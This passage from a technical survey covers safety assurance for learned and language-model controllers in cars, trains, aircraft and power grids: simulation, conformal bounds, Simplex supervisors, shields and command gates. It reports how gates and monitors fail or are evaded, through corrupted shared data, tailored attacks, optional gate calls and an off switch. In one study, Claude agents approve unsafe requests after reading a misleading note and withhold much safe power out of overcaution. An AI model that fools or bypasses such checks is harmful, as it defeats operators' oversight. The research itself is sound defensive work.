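Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively few miles and where several made serious mistakes in 2026. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes a recall notice that describes six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day. Each time, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area led to the recall of about 4,000 vehicles.

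Waymo suspended freeway rides in May, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company can show that they safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

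Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in its injury statistics even if those had covered freeways. Each was still a hazard because a worker could have been standing in the closed lane, but a count of crashes reveals such a fault only after it has caused a crash.

The incidents also conflict with the 3/N rule's assumption that failures are independent. All the cars run similar software, so one confusing closure can mislead every car that reaches it. Many miles driven without incident on open lanes are little evidence of how the cars will handle closed ones. Flooded roads raise the same problem. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes another recall, after an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and drove on.

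### Rare-event simulation

Engineers can create dangerous situations in a simulator instead of waiting for them on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such a test covers crashes that people have caused, so it may miss mistakes that a driverless car makes but people rarely do.

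To estimate how often a system fails, engineers have to simulate random disturbances, which is slow when failures are rare. If the probability of failure is P per run, the relative error of an estimate from N runs is about 1/√(PN). Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% therefore takes 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. Let f(w) be the real probability of a disturbance w and g(w) its probability in the simulator. The estimate is:

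> (1/N) × the sum of f(w)/g(w) over all runs that fail

Suppose a train passes a red signal only if its wheels slip and its speed sensor fails, and these events are independent, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The true probability of failure is then one in a million. If the simulator raises the probability of each event to one half, about a quarter of runs fail. Each failed run counts as only (0.001/0.5)², or four millionths, of a failure, so the estimate is still about one in a million. About 300 runs are now enough for an error of 10%.

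Multilevel splitting suits accidents that develop gradually. Whenever the gap to an obstacle falls below a first threshold, the simulator saves the state of the run. It then starts many new runs from the saved states and repeats the process for smaller gaps. If there are six thresholds, the last of which is a collision, and a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next threshold, the probability of a collision is one in a million.

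When engineers do not know which disturbances are dangerous, they can use a program to search for them. Ritchie Lee and colleagues (2015) applied this method, called adaptive stress testing, to the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Their program looked for the most likely sequences of events that end in a near collision. The search gives engineers examples to study, but it does not provide a failure rate.

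Rare-event simulation gives a statistical guarantee about the world model. If conditions change in a way that the model includes, engineers can often reuse the old runs. If wheel slip becomes twice as likely, they double the weight of each failed run. But the estimate doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. A simulator without closed ramps would never have produced the Phoenix incidents, however many runs it made. Importance sampling can also miss failures that the model includes. If g makes some type of failure very unlikely, the runs may contain no example of it, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of a problem.

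### Conformal prediction

Statistics can also bound the error of a sensor. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. In conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, engineers collect n calibration examples that they did not use in training and for which they know the true distance. They calculate the error on each and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To allow a failure probability of α, they take the error in position k, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

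> k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

If q is that error, the next image satisfies:

> P(error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and α = 0.01, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 3 metres, the next estimate has at least a 99% probability of being within 3 metres of the truth.

The proof requires no knowledge of the network because it assumes only that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990.

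The probability is an average over all conditions in the data. If 9% of the images were taken at night, the bound could hold for 99.9% of daytime images but only 90% of night-time ones, and the average would still be 99%. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately if they have enough examples of each. Very small failure probabilities are as hard to reach as with the 3/N rule. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 examples for a failure probability of α, or about a billion for 10⁻⁹.

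When conditions change, the examples are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. A camera calibrated in clear weather has no guaranteed error bound in fog. If engineers can limit the change so that no event's probability shifts by more than d, the bound still holds with a probability of at least 1 − α − d. But nobody can measure d for weather that has not yet occurred.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, drops the exchangeability assumption. It widens the error bound after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so that the long-run share of misses approaches α whatever the data. This works well for forecasts of grid demand, where the true value is known within hours. It is less useful for obstacle detection, because a collision may be the first sign of a miss and the method does not limit when misses occur.

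### Perception contracts

A bound on sensing error is more useful when engineers include it in a proof about the controller. A perception contract limits how far the sensor's estimate may be from the true value. In the control proof, engineers treat every error within that limit as a possible disturbance, so they don't have to describe the images.

The car in the cruise-control proof needs 33.3 metres to stop from a closing speed of 20 metres per second. The controller reads the camera's estimate of the gap every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 2 metres. If the contract limits the camera's overestimate to 3 metres, the controller must brake once the estimate falls below 33.3 + 2 + 3 = 38.3 metres. While the estimate is above that, the true gap is at least 35.3 metres, so the car can wait for the next reading and still stop in time. The proof applies to any network that meets the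 contract.

The contract can allow harmless errors, such as when the camera underestimates the gap and the car brakes early. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Angello Astorga and colleagues (2023) define a contract as the errors that a controller can tolerate while its safety condition remains true. They developed algorithms that derive contracts from a finite set of images, and tested them on lane tracking for an electric vehicle and on an agricultural robot. The contract must also cover detection, because a camera that misses an obstacle provides no estimate.

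Engineers still have to show that the network meets the contract, and for a camera the evidence is statistical. Conformal prediction can provide it, but a bound on the error in a single image is too weak. At ten images a second, a five-second approach contains 50 images, and a 1% chance of exceeding the bound on each allows up to a 50% chance of exceeding it at least once. Consecutive images are also too similar to be exchangeable. Engineers can instead record 999 whole approaches and take the largest error from each. The 990th smallest of these errors then bounds the error of every reading in a new approach with at least 99% probability.

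That makes the chance of a collision at most 1% per approach, if the rest of the model is correct. Most violations of the contract would not end in a crash, so the real risk is probably much lower, but the proof cannot show this. The 1% bound is still far weaker than a target of 10⁻⁹.

A change in conditions can invalidate the contract without invalidating the control proof. If fog increases the camera's largest error from 3 to 8 metres, the car may start braking 5 metres too late and hit the obstacle at nearly 8 metres per second. The same formula gives a new braking threshold of 43.3 metres, so engineers would not have to repeat the control proof. They would have to measure the camera's errors in fog beforehand, and the car would need a reliable way to detect fog and switch to the new threshold.

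## How can an unproved controller be kept safe while it runs?

A rule such as "brake once the estimated gap falls below 38.3 metres" protects a car whatever the rest of its software does. Runtime assurance extends this idea to whole control systems. Engineers place a small supervisor between the main controller and the equipment, where it can block or replace any action. They prove that the supervisor and its backup controller are safe, and leave the main controller unproved. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting a learned controller's authority instead of fully verifying it. In principle, designers can then make the learned controller any size and retrain it without repeating the proof.

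### A train that must be able to stop

Suppose a learned controller drives a train. The supervisor needs the speed v, the length d of free track ahead, the deceleration b that the brakes can guarantee, and the delay τ before they take hold. The train covers vτ during the delay and v²/(2b) while braking, so it can stop in time if:

> h = d − v²/(2b) − vτ ≥ 0

At 40 metres per second, with b = 0.5 metres per second squared and τ = 2 seconds, the train needs 1,600 + 80 = 1,680 metres to stop. With 2,000 metres of free track, h is 320 metres. At 44 metres per second the train needs 2,024 metres, so h is −24 metres and full braking comes too late. With 2,000 metres of track, the supervisor must act before the speed passes 43.7 metres per second.

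The supervisor can do this by calculating what h would be after the next action. Suppose it does so once a second, and the train is moving at 43 metres per second with 2,000 metres free, so h is 65. The main controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. That would bring h to about −22 a second later, so the supervisor blocks the command and holds the speed instead, which leaves h at 22. Holding the speed for another second would bring h to −21, so the supervisor applies the brakes, and the train stops 22 metres before the end of the free track.

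The formula assumes that the train does not speed up during the delay. If the motors kept accelerating the train at 0.5 metres per second squared for those two seconds, a train at 40 metres per second would need 1,762 metres to stop instead of 1,680. The brake command therefore has to cut the motors' power at once.

Wet rails reduce b because the wheels slip at a lower braking force. The table shows the effect with 2,000 metres of free track. The lower values of b are illustrative.

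| Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Distance needed at 40 m/s | h at 40 m/s | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,680 m | 320 m | 43.7 m/s |
| 0.4 | 2,080 m | −80 m | 39.2 m/s |
| 0.3 | 2,747 m | −747 m | 34.0 m/s |

If the supervisor assumes a braking rate b of 0.5 m/s² but the rails allow only 0.3, it calculates that the train will stop with 320 metres to spare when it will actually overrun by 747 metres. Measuring the slip after braking begins does not help, because the train may already be too close to stop in time. Engineers can use the wet-rail value of b all year, which makes trains slower on dry days, or they can lower b when a reliable warning of poor adhesion arrives early enough.

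### Simplex

This arrangement is an example of the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. The architecture has since spread to flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system, a simple safe controller that stands by, and a monitor that determines when to switch between them. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on critical systems and to update software while it was running.

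The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover the system. For a balancing pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used a Lyapunov function to find a set of states from which the backup is certain to bring the pendulum upright. They had no such function for a small rover, so they set limits on its speed and distance to obstacles instead. They mention that a neural network could estimate the safe set, but advise certifying that network before use. Industry may not accept one at all, as Fink, Adiego and colleagues note in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511, a safety standard for process plants, does not consider neural networks for safety functions.

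The supervisor also needs a rule for returning control. If the train's supervisor did so as soon as h allowed it, the main controller might accelerate and trigger the brakes again, repeating the cycle every few seconds. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. A common remedy is to wait until the margin is comfortably large, for example until h exceeds 100 metres.

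Simplex lets the main controller work only in states where engineers have proved that the backup can take over. If they can prove this for only a small set of them, the backup often takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges this set for a mobile robot by switching among several backup controllers. The robot stayed safe both when the researchers injected faults and when its main controller was a neural network trained to imitate examples.

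### Shields built from temporal logic

A shield checks each action the controller proposes and replaces only the unsafe ones. Engineers write a safety rule in temporal logic. A program then treats the rule as a game between the shield and its surroundings, and finds every state from which the shield can keep the rule forever, even if the surroundings always respond in the worst way. While the controller runs, the shield allows an action only if it leads to another of these states. The method needs a finite number of states, so engineers divide speeds and positions into bands.

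*How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (2023) applies a shield to a metro train that learns to drive by reinforcement learning. For a line with a limit of 120 kilometres per hour, the example rule includes:

> □(speed > 1) and □(speed < 119)

Other clauses require the train to coast between accelerating and braking. Taken literally, the rule forbids the train from ever stopping, so it can apply only between stations. The coasting clause would also delay emergency braking by one step unless engineers added an exception.

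The game matters because a state can satisfy the rule now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a train is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, 100 metres before the limit drops to 60, and can brake at 1.2 metres per second squared. It is within the current limit, but it needs 206 metres to slow to 60. A shield that compared only the current speed with the current limit would intervene too late.

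The researchers simulated Chengdu's metro line 17, with eight stretches of track in each direction and two learning algorithms. When the shield rejected an action, a search that looked several steps ahead chose a safe replacement. Most decisions took less than 0.02 seconds, well within a typical control cycle of 0.2 seconds. No train exceeded its speed limit, but the average journey was longer than scheduled in 30 of the 32 combinations of track and algorithm. In five of those, it was late by more than the permitted 30 seconds. In the worst case, a run scheduled to take 86 seconds took 136. The shield did not enforce punctuality, and the reward for arriving on time evidently did not compensate.

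### Barrier-function filters

Braking force and electrical power vary continuously, so a supervisor can often correct an action slightly instead of replacing it. A barrier-function filter looks for the permitted action u that is closest to the requested action u₀:

> minimise |u − u₀|², subject to h′(x, u) ≥ −γh(x) and u within the equipment's limits

Here x is the state, h is a barrier function and h′ is its rate of change, which depends on the action u. The positive number γ sets how fast the margin h may shrink. When h is large, the constraint rarely changes the action, and when h reaches zero, the constraint stops it from falling below zero. If h′ is linear in u, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

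For the train, u is its acceleration, and the constraint becomes:

> u ≤ (γh − v) / (v/b + τ)

With γ = 0.2 per second, a train at 40 metres per second may accelerate at up to 0.29 metres per second squared when h is 320 metres. When h is 200 metres, it may only hold its speed, and when h is zero, it must brake at 0.49, just under the guaranteed 0.5. If the main controller's command is below the bound, the filter does not change it. The calculation assumes that the train responds at once. If the brakes take two seconds to respond, engineers have to apply the filter to the state predicted two seconds ahead.

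Power grids can use the same method to keep frequency within limits. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) defines h as the distance between the measured frequency and its limit. If the frequency is 0.02 hertz above the lower limit and γ = 5 per second, the filter allows it to fall by at most 0.1 hertz per second. If it is falling faster, the filter raises the inverters' power output.

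An ideal filter provably keeps the frequency within its limits, but it needs data from the whole grid. A practical version runs separately at each inverter and uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. A proven bound limits how far the grid's behaviour under this version can differ from its behaviour under the ideal filter. The bound grows with measurement errors and with the filter's response time.

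The local filters were then tested in a detailed simulation of a standard 39-bus grid. Demand jumped by 525 megawatts across three buses, and the frequency at the inverters had to stay within 0.07 hertz of nominal. Without the filters, the frequency fell too low at several inverters, but with them it stayed within the limit at every inverter. The filters corrected conventional controllers, so the test does not show how they would interact with a learned one.

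### Flight tests on a modified F-16

An aircraft cannot stop to stay safe as a train can, so its backup must be a manoeuvre. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a level 180-degree turn. Its supervisor, Guardrails, simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state. It sets the barrier function h to the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path, which must end with the turn complete. As long as h is at least zero, the aircraft can still complete the turn without breaching a limit. Engineers therefore do not have to derive a barrier function by hand for a complicated system.

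Guardrails doesn't solve an optimisation problem. It blends the two commands:

> command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take effect. At the limit, h is zero and λ is one, so the backup has full control. When βh is 1, the backup supplies 37% of the command, and when βh is 5, it supplies less than 1%.

In September 2024, the team tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and outside a forbidden area, even while the pilot kept steering towards it. The researchers report a 100% success rate, but the g-force exceeded its limits several times by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited only the commanded g-force, because its simplified model assumed that the actual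 g-force never exceeds the commanded g-force.

The model also left out changes in airspeed, so the guarantee did not cover the rapid loss of speed that occurred in some tests. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

The VISTA can also fly under an AI pilot, but these flights did not use one. A hostile human tests a supervisor hard, though a faulty network could change its commands faster than a person can. Learned flight control under supervision has mostly been tested in simulation. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned policy with a conventional controller on a model of the F-18. The learned policy can add only a bounded correction, and a filter limits how far and how fast the control surfaces move. In simulated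 recoveries from abnormal attitudes, the combination gave the best overall trade-off of the controllers compared. But limits on the control surfaces do not by themselves keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude.

### What the supervisor depends on

A supervisor can protect only against dangers that its inputs reveal. If the train's supervisor takes the free distance d from the same camera network as the main controller, both will miss any obstacle that the network misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies supervision to perception, and favours a different algorithm or type of sensor over several copies of the same one. Noise is a problem for grid filters, and *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating a rate of change directly from measured frequency amplifies errors. If noise alone makes two readings taken 0.01 seconds apart differ by 0.001 hertz,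 the frequency appears to be changing by 0.1 hertz per second.

The backup must also work from every state in which it may take over. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese repeated their test with limits on the inverters' power. The filters at two buses required more power than was available, and at one of them the frequency fell below its limit. The proof for the ideal filter assumes enough spare power, so operators would have to reserve it in advance.

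A shield for a learned grid operator failed in a similar way. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), the shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its thermal limit, a loading of 1. In 20 test episodes on a 14-bus grid, a line failed and the agent had to keep the grid running for 200 steps.

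| | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Rejected actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 50 | 1.21 | – |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival time, but average peak loading was still 14% above the limit it was meant to enforce. According to the paper's appendix, the shield replaced a rejected action with no action at all, which is a poor backup on a grid that is already overloaded. The two-level policy, which chooses among broader actions, did much better, but its shield rejected only one action every four episodes, so most of the improvement came from the policy. On a larger grid, the plain policy survived all 200 steps without a shield. Malik's paper also describes the backup inconsistently, so its figures deserve less weight than those from the frequency study.

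Safeguards must also act quickly enough. In the frequency study, violations appeared once the filter's time constant exceeded about 0.012 seconds, and they appeared sooner in the detailed grid model than in the simplified one used for the design. Learned controllers add their own delays because graphics processors are fast on average but unpredictable in the worst case. Nesti and colleagues treat a late output as a fault, so the monitor switches to the backup when the network misses its deadline.

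Every command must pass through the supervisor. Nesti and colleagues run the network and the supervisor on one chip but in two isolated virtual machines. Only the supervisor's machine handles the sensors and motors, so the network cannot control the motors directly, even if an attacker takes over the network. The F-16's pilot could switch Guardrails off, and did so in one test. That option is a sensible precaution for a human pilot, but it would let a learned controller bypass the guarantee.

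### The cost of intervention

A cautious supervisor can keep a system safe but make it nearly useless. Assuming wet rails all year slows the train by almost ten metres per second. Frequent corrections can also wear out equipment and make passengers uncomfortable, and Jäger and colleagues list chattering, the rapid switching of commands, as a drawback of filters. A safe intervention can also stop a vehicle from completing its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that driving supervisors mainly check for collisions and road edges, not whether the vehicle can still reach its destination.

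Agents trained with a supervisor can come to depend on it. When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the agent receives the reward for the safe action and no sign that its choice was wrong. In the metro study, a controller stuck on full acceleration might still have completed a journey, because the shield would slow the train whenever it came close to the speed limit. The study therefore counted how often the shield intervened when trained networks were moved to new stretches of track, and compared the count with that of such a controller. A clean safety record with the shield on is little evidence that the agent is safe by itself. If the shield then fails, or works with the wrong braking figure, the system loses its only protection.

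Better training can make a controller less dependent on its shield. In the metro study, a second network learned from the best complete journeys, including the shield's replacement actions. This reduced the shield's interventions by up to 81% in training and up to 100% in operation, depending on the track, compared with an ordinary shielded agent. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) takes a similar approach to grid voltage, with the agent learning from human guidance that identifies unsafe actions and supplies corrections. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) designs a drone's learned controller so that it does not work against its safety filter.

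A controller trained to operate safely still needs the supervisor. The agent in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) was trained to respect voltage limits, with a language model guiding its decisions. It did better than every other method in the comparison but still had a voltage violation rate of 1.441% on a 36-bus grid.

Filters based on a learned model of the plant need a margin for the model's errors. Engineers usually measure those errors while one particular controller is running, so the margin may not hold for another. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such margins on newly trained controllers. The same margin covered the model's error in 0.3% to 95% of cases, depending on the controller, because each one drives the system into different states. The paper also corrects an earlier version that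 reported no violations on a pole-balancing task. A new evaluation found violations in about 14% of steps. Walking robots lost most of their reward when the margin was large enough to certify them.

If engineers retrain the main controller, a guarantee based on this kind of margin no longer holds. The train's supervisor avoids this problem because b and τ describe the brakes and rails, which stay the same whichever network controls the train.

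## What can be guaranteed when the agent is a language model?

The train's supervisor would also work if a language model drove the train. Researchers take the same approach to language-model agents in grids, cars and drones. They guarantee properties of the model's actions without verifying the model itself.

### Why the model itself is out of reach

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Engineers could in principle prove facts about it, as they did about the ACAS Xu networks, but in practice it is far too large. The biggest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, while a language model that runs on a laptop can have 8 billion. Stored as 32-bit numbers, 8 billion parameters take up 32 gigabytes of memory, more than the 24 gigabytes on the largest graphics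 processor that Ladner and colleagues offered the entrants.

Adding hardware only partly solves the problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split the calculation between two graphics processors. One technique halved the memory but loosened the bounds by hundreds of units on a small digit-recognition network. Another cut peak memory by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds.

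Text inputs also make verification difficult. Engineers can specify speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second as a numeric range, but they can't do the same for every work order that an agent might read. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token inputs, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all.

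Even a verifier with unlimited computing power would need a specification. A requirement such as "voltage is at least 0.95" can be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "a sensible answer to the operator's question". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that anyone who could formalise correctness in such cases would probably not need a neural network. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) say that nobody can verify the language model that commands their drones, because of the missing specification, the model's size and the randomness of its answers.

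Language models are also slow. *REINS* (2026) puts the time available for a driving decision at about 50 milliseconds, but a query to a language model takes seconds. In the drone study, median response times ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 seconds across models, and individual responses had no upper time limit. A car at 30 metres per second travels 93 metres in 3.1 seconds. Any guarantee with a deadline therefore has to come from faster software beneath the model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, likewise places the guarantee in a fast, certified component such as a safety filter. According to the survey, the main open problem is combining existing safety mechanisms into one system with an end-to-end proof.

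### From a request to a released command

Suppose a work order asks a grid agent to take one of two parallel lines out of service. As in the earlier N-1 example, each line carries 60 megawatts and can carry up to 100.

The agent reads the order and proposes a typed command, such as "open line 7", from a fixed list and with fields of fixed types. Software rejects any command that is not on the list or that names a nonexistent line. This command is well formed, so it goes to a solver, an ordinary power-flow program, which applies it to a copy of the grid's current state and finds that the other line would carry 120 megawatts. A gate compares this with the limit of 100 and refuses the command. A human operator receives the refused command with a list of the limits it would have broken. If the command had passed, the gate would have sent it to the control system. The agent has no credentials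 for operating the equipment itself.

A Simplex monitor would switch to a backup controller at this point, but here a person usually takes over. That suits decisions that can wait for minutes.

Rojas and colleagues apply the same principle to numbers. A figure may reach the operator only if a trusted tool calculated it and it passed a check. If the check fails, the agent must report the failure instead of supplying a plausible number. In one test, a language model that scheduled electric-car charging by itself exceeded the site's 50-kilowatt limit, while an agent that gave the problem to an optimisation program broke no hard limit on any of 20 days.

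Giving a language model better information does not remove the need for a deterministic check on its commands. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), language models directed crews of robots. Even when the models had access to a register of what each robot could do, 23 to 29% of their commands were unsafe. A deterministic check on every command stopped all the unsafe ones. Such checks are still uncommon, and Al-Refai and colleagues list limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring among the gaps that recur in both power systems and vehicles.

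### TwinGridShield

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, turns this pattern into a formal rule for a transmission grid. The agent can change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the demand at a bus or do nothing. The solver uses DC power flow, a linear approximation in which the power on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. It ignores voltage levels and reactive power, but it is very fast. With x for the present state, a for the proposed command and f for the solver's prediction, the rule is:

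> Release a only if a is well formed and f(x, a) lies in S.

S is the set of safe states, in which the grid is in one piece, every line and generator is within its limits, and the disconnected demand stays below a fixed amount.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid out of S, under three assumptions:

- Every command passes through the gate.
- The equipment carries out only released commands.
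- The solver exactly predicts every quantity that S limits.

Engineers can make the first two assumptions true by controlling access to the equipment. The third is about the physical grid and is never exactly true.

The test used a standard grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines. The commands came from a random source, not a language model. In 500 trials that simulated a manipulated agent, the source was set to produce an unsafe command 84% of the time, and it produced 421. A check of the format alone let all 421 through, and a filter for suspicious wording in the agent's input let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through, blocked no safe commands and typically took 0.18 milliseconds.

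Zero was expected because the gate used the same model and limits that determined which commands counted as unsafe. As Rafy says, this confirms that the program follows its own rule, not that the rule is safe when that model is wrong. The random source is a fair test of the gate because the gate treats a command the same way whatever produced it. But the 84% is a setting of the experiment, so it is not evidence of how often a language model would propose an unsafe command.

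Rafy then made the real grid differ from the gate's model. The table shows the percentage of unsafe commands that the gate released.

| Size of the error | None | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load at each bus differs by up to this much | 0 | 1.94 | 4.02 | 5.63 |
| True line ratings are lower by this much | 0 | 10.24 | 16.85 | 30.09 |

Load errors at different buses partly cancel out, but the rating errors are all in the same direction. If the model rates a line at 100 megawatts and its true rating is 80, the gate will release a command that puts 95 megawatts on it. Such errors are realistic, since a line can carry less power on a hot, still day. Engineers could give the gate lower ratings, but it would then block some safe commands.

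### When the agent and the gate share bad data

A cautious margin protects against errors of a known size. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines a harder case, in which the agent and the gate rely on the same corrupted data.

The setting is a simulated 123-bus feeder with 26 solar plants. The agent asks the operator to let some plants feed in more power. This raises the voltage, which must not exceed 1.05 times nominal. A conventional gate estimates the present voltages, runs standard tests for bad data, adds the rise its network model predicts, and compares the result with the limit. Xia made the 1,654 requests difficult by keeping them near the limit. The safe requests would bring the highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495, and the unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065.

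With correct data, the conventional gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. With corrupted data, it approved 95% of unsafe requests. The agent and the gate agreed only because both relied on the same false data about the feeder. With a safety margin of 1%, the gate still approved 22% of unsafe requests and refused every safe one.

Xia's alternative gate adds voltage readings from four customer meters, which reach it by a separate route. It picks the points where it expects the action to raise the voltage most and checks at each one that:

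> measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

Suppose the true voltage is 1.040, the corrupted estimate is 1.030 and the predicted rise is 0.015. The conventional gate calculates 1.045 and approves the request. The new gate adds the predicted rise to a meter reading of 1.039, gets 1.054 and refuses. If a request passes this check, the new gate first carries out a quarter or half of it and compares the actual rise with the prediction.

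This gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under the same corruption, and none of those pushed the voltage above 1.055. With correct data, it refused 22% of safe requests. That figure would be much lower in ordinary operation because refusals were concentrated among the requests closest to the limit.

Xia also proves a bound that holds even when predictions are inexact. If a meter reads too low by at most e and the model underestimates the rise by at most η, the voltage at that meter can exceed the limit by at most e + η, however corrupted the other data are. With typical errors of 0.003 and 0.0008, the bound is about 0.004. It covers only points with a meter reading.

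The readings must also be able to override the other data. When Xia fed the same four readings into the conventional estimate instead, the corrupted data outweighed them. With both methods set to refuse about the same share of safe requests, 32% of unsafe requests were approved using the estimate, compared with 8% using the direct check.

The new gate did worse when the corruption was tailored to it, approving 20% of unsafe requests. The estimate with the added meter readings approved 78% when the corruption was tailored to that estimate. An earlier version of the new gate had approved 87%, because it still took one input for its predicted rise from the corrupted data. Xia replaced that input with the operator's own commanded settings. The 20% applies to the attacks Xia's search found, and a better search might find worse ones.

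Unintentional errors in the utility's records can also cause both gates to approve unsafe requests. When the records listed a solar plant on the wrong one of the feeder's three phases, the conventional gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new one approved 12%. The meters helped less here because the same records assign each meter to a phase.

### Agents that can call the gate

Xia then let three Claude models make the decisions, with access to the meters but no gate. Under corrupted data, they read the meters in most episodes, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. But nothing required the models to read the meters, and a misleading note in the data led two of the three to approve unsafe requests. The models were also overcautious. With correct data, they released only 68 to 76% of the power in safe requests, while a simple script behind the new gate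 released 96%.

In a further study, two of the models could call the gate as a tool, and they did so in 93 to 100% of episodes. Making the call compulsory did not reduce violations, which rose from 10 to 12 in 164 requests for one model and from 11 to 14 for the other. These differences are small enough to be chance. The gate had wrongly approved the requests behind nearly all of these violations, mostly because of the errors in the phase records.

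Forcing these models to use the gate would therefore have helped little, but a guarantee must also cover agents that behave worse. A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the call was optional and none when it was compulsory, though in the compulsory case it also released no power. Rafy's first assumption, that every command passes through the gate, holds only if the gate is compulsory.

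### Language models that drive and fly

On a road, the solver must predict what other people will do. In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) let a language model rank three manoeuvres, such as "accelerate and change to the right lane". A program translates each one into temporal logic and computes the car's reachable set, leaving out every state in which the car would hit another vehicle at its predicted position. If the set becomes empty at any step, the car cannot complete the manoeuvre safely, and the program tries the next one. If all three fail, or the model does not respond in time, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory that the software calculates in parallel.

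In one example, the model was told to "drive faster" as the car approached a junction. Its first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, but the vehicle ahead made the reachable set for that manoeuvre empty after 2.4 seconds. Its second choice, to keep speed and change lane, also failed, so the car slowed down in its own lane.

The table compares the method with DiLu, a language-model planner without a formal check, in simulated motorway traffic. Each value is based on 30 six-second runs. The three values in each cell are for four lanes with light traffic, four lanes with dense traffic and five lanes with dense traffic.

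| | Runs without a collision (%) | Distance travelled (m) | Time in fail-safe braking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93 / 53 / 77 | 117 / 95 / 102 | – |
| SanDRA, likeliest motion of others | 83 / 73 / 83 | 114 / 94 / 99 | 7 / 7 / 7 |
| SanDRA, all allowed motions of others | 100 / 100 / 100 | 114 / 89 / 86 | 4 / 7 / 8 |
| SanDRA, all allowed motions and traffic rules | 100 / 100 / 100 | 86 / 70 / 72 | 26 / 27 / 26 |

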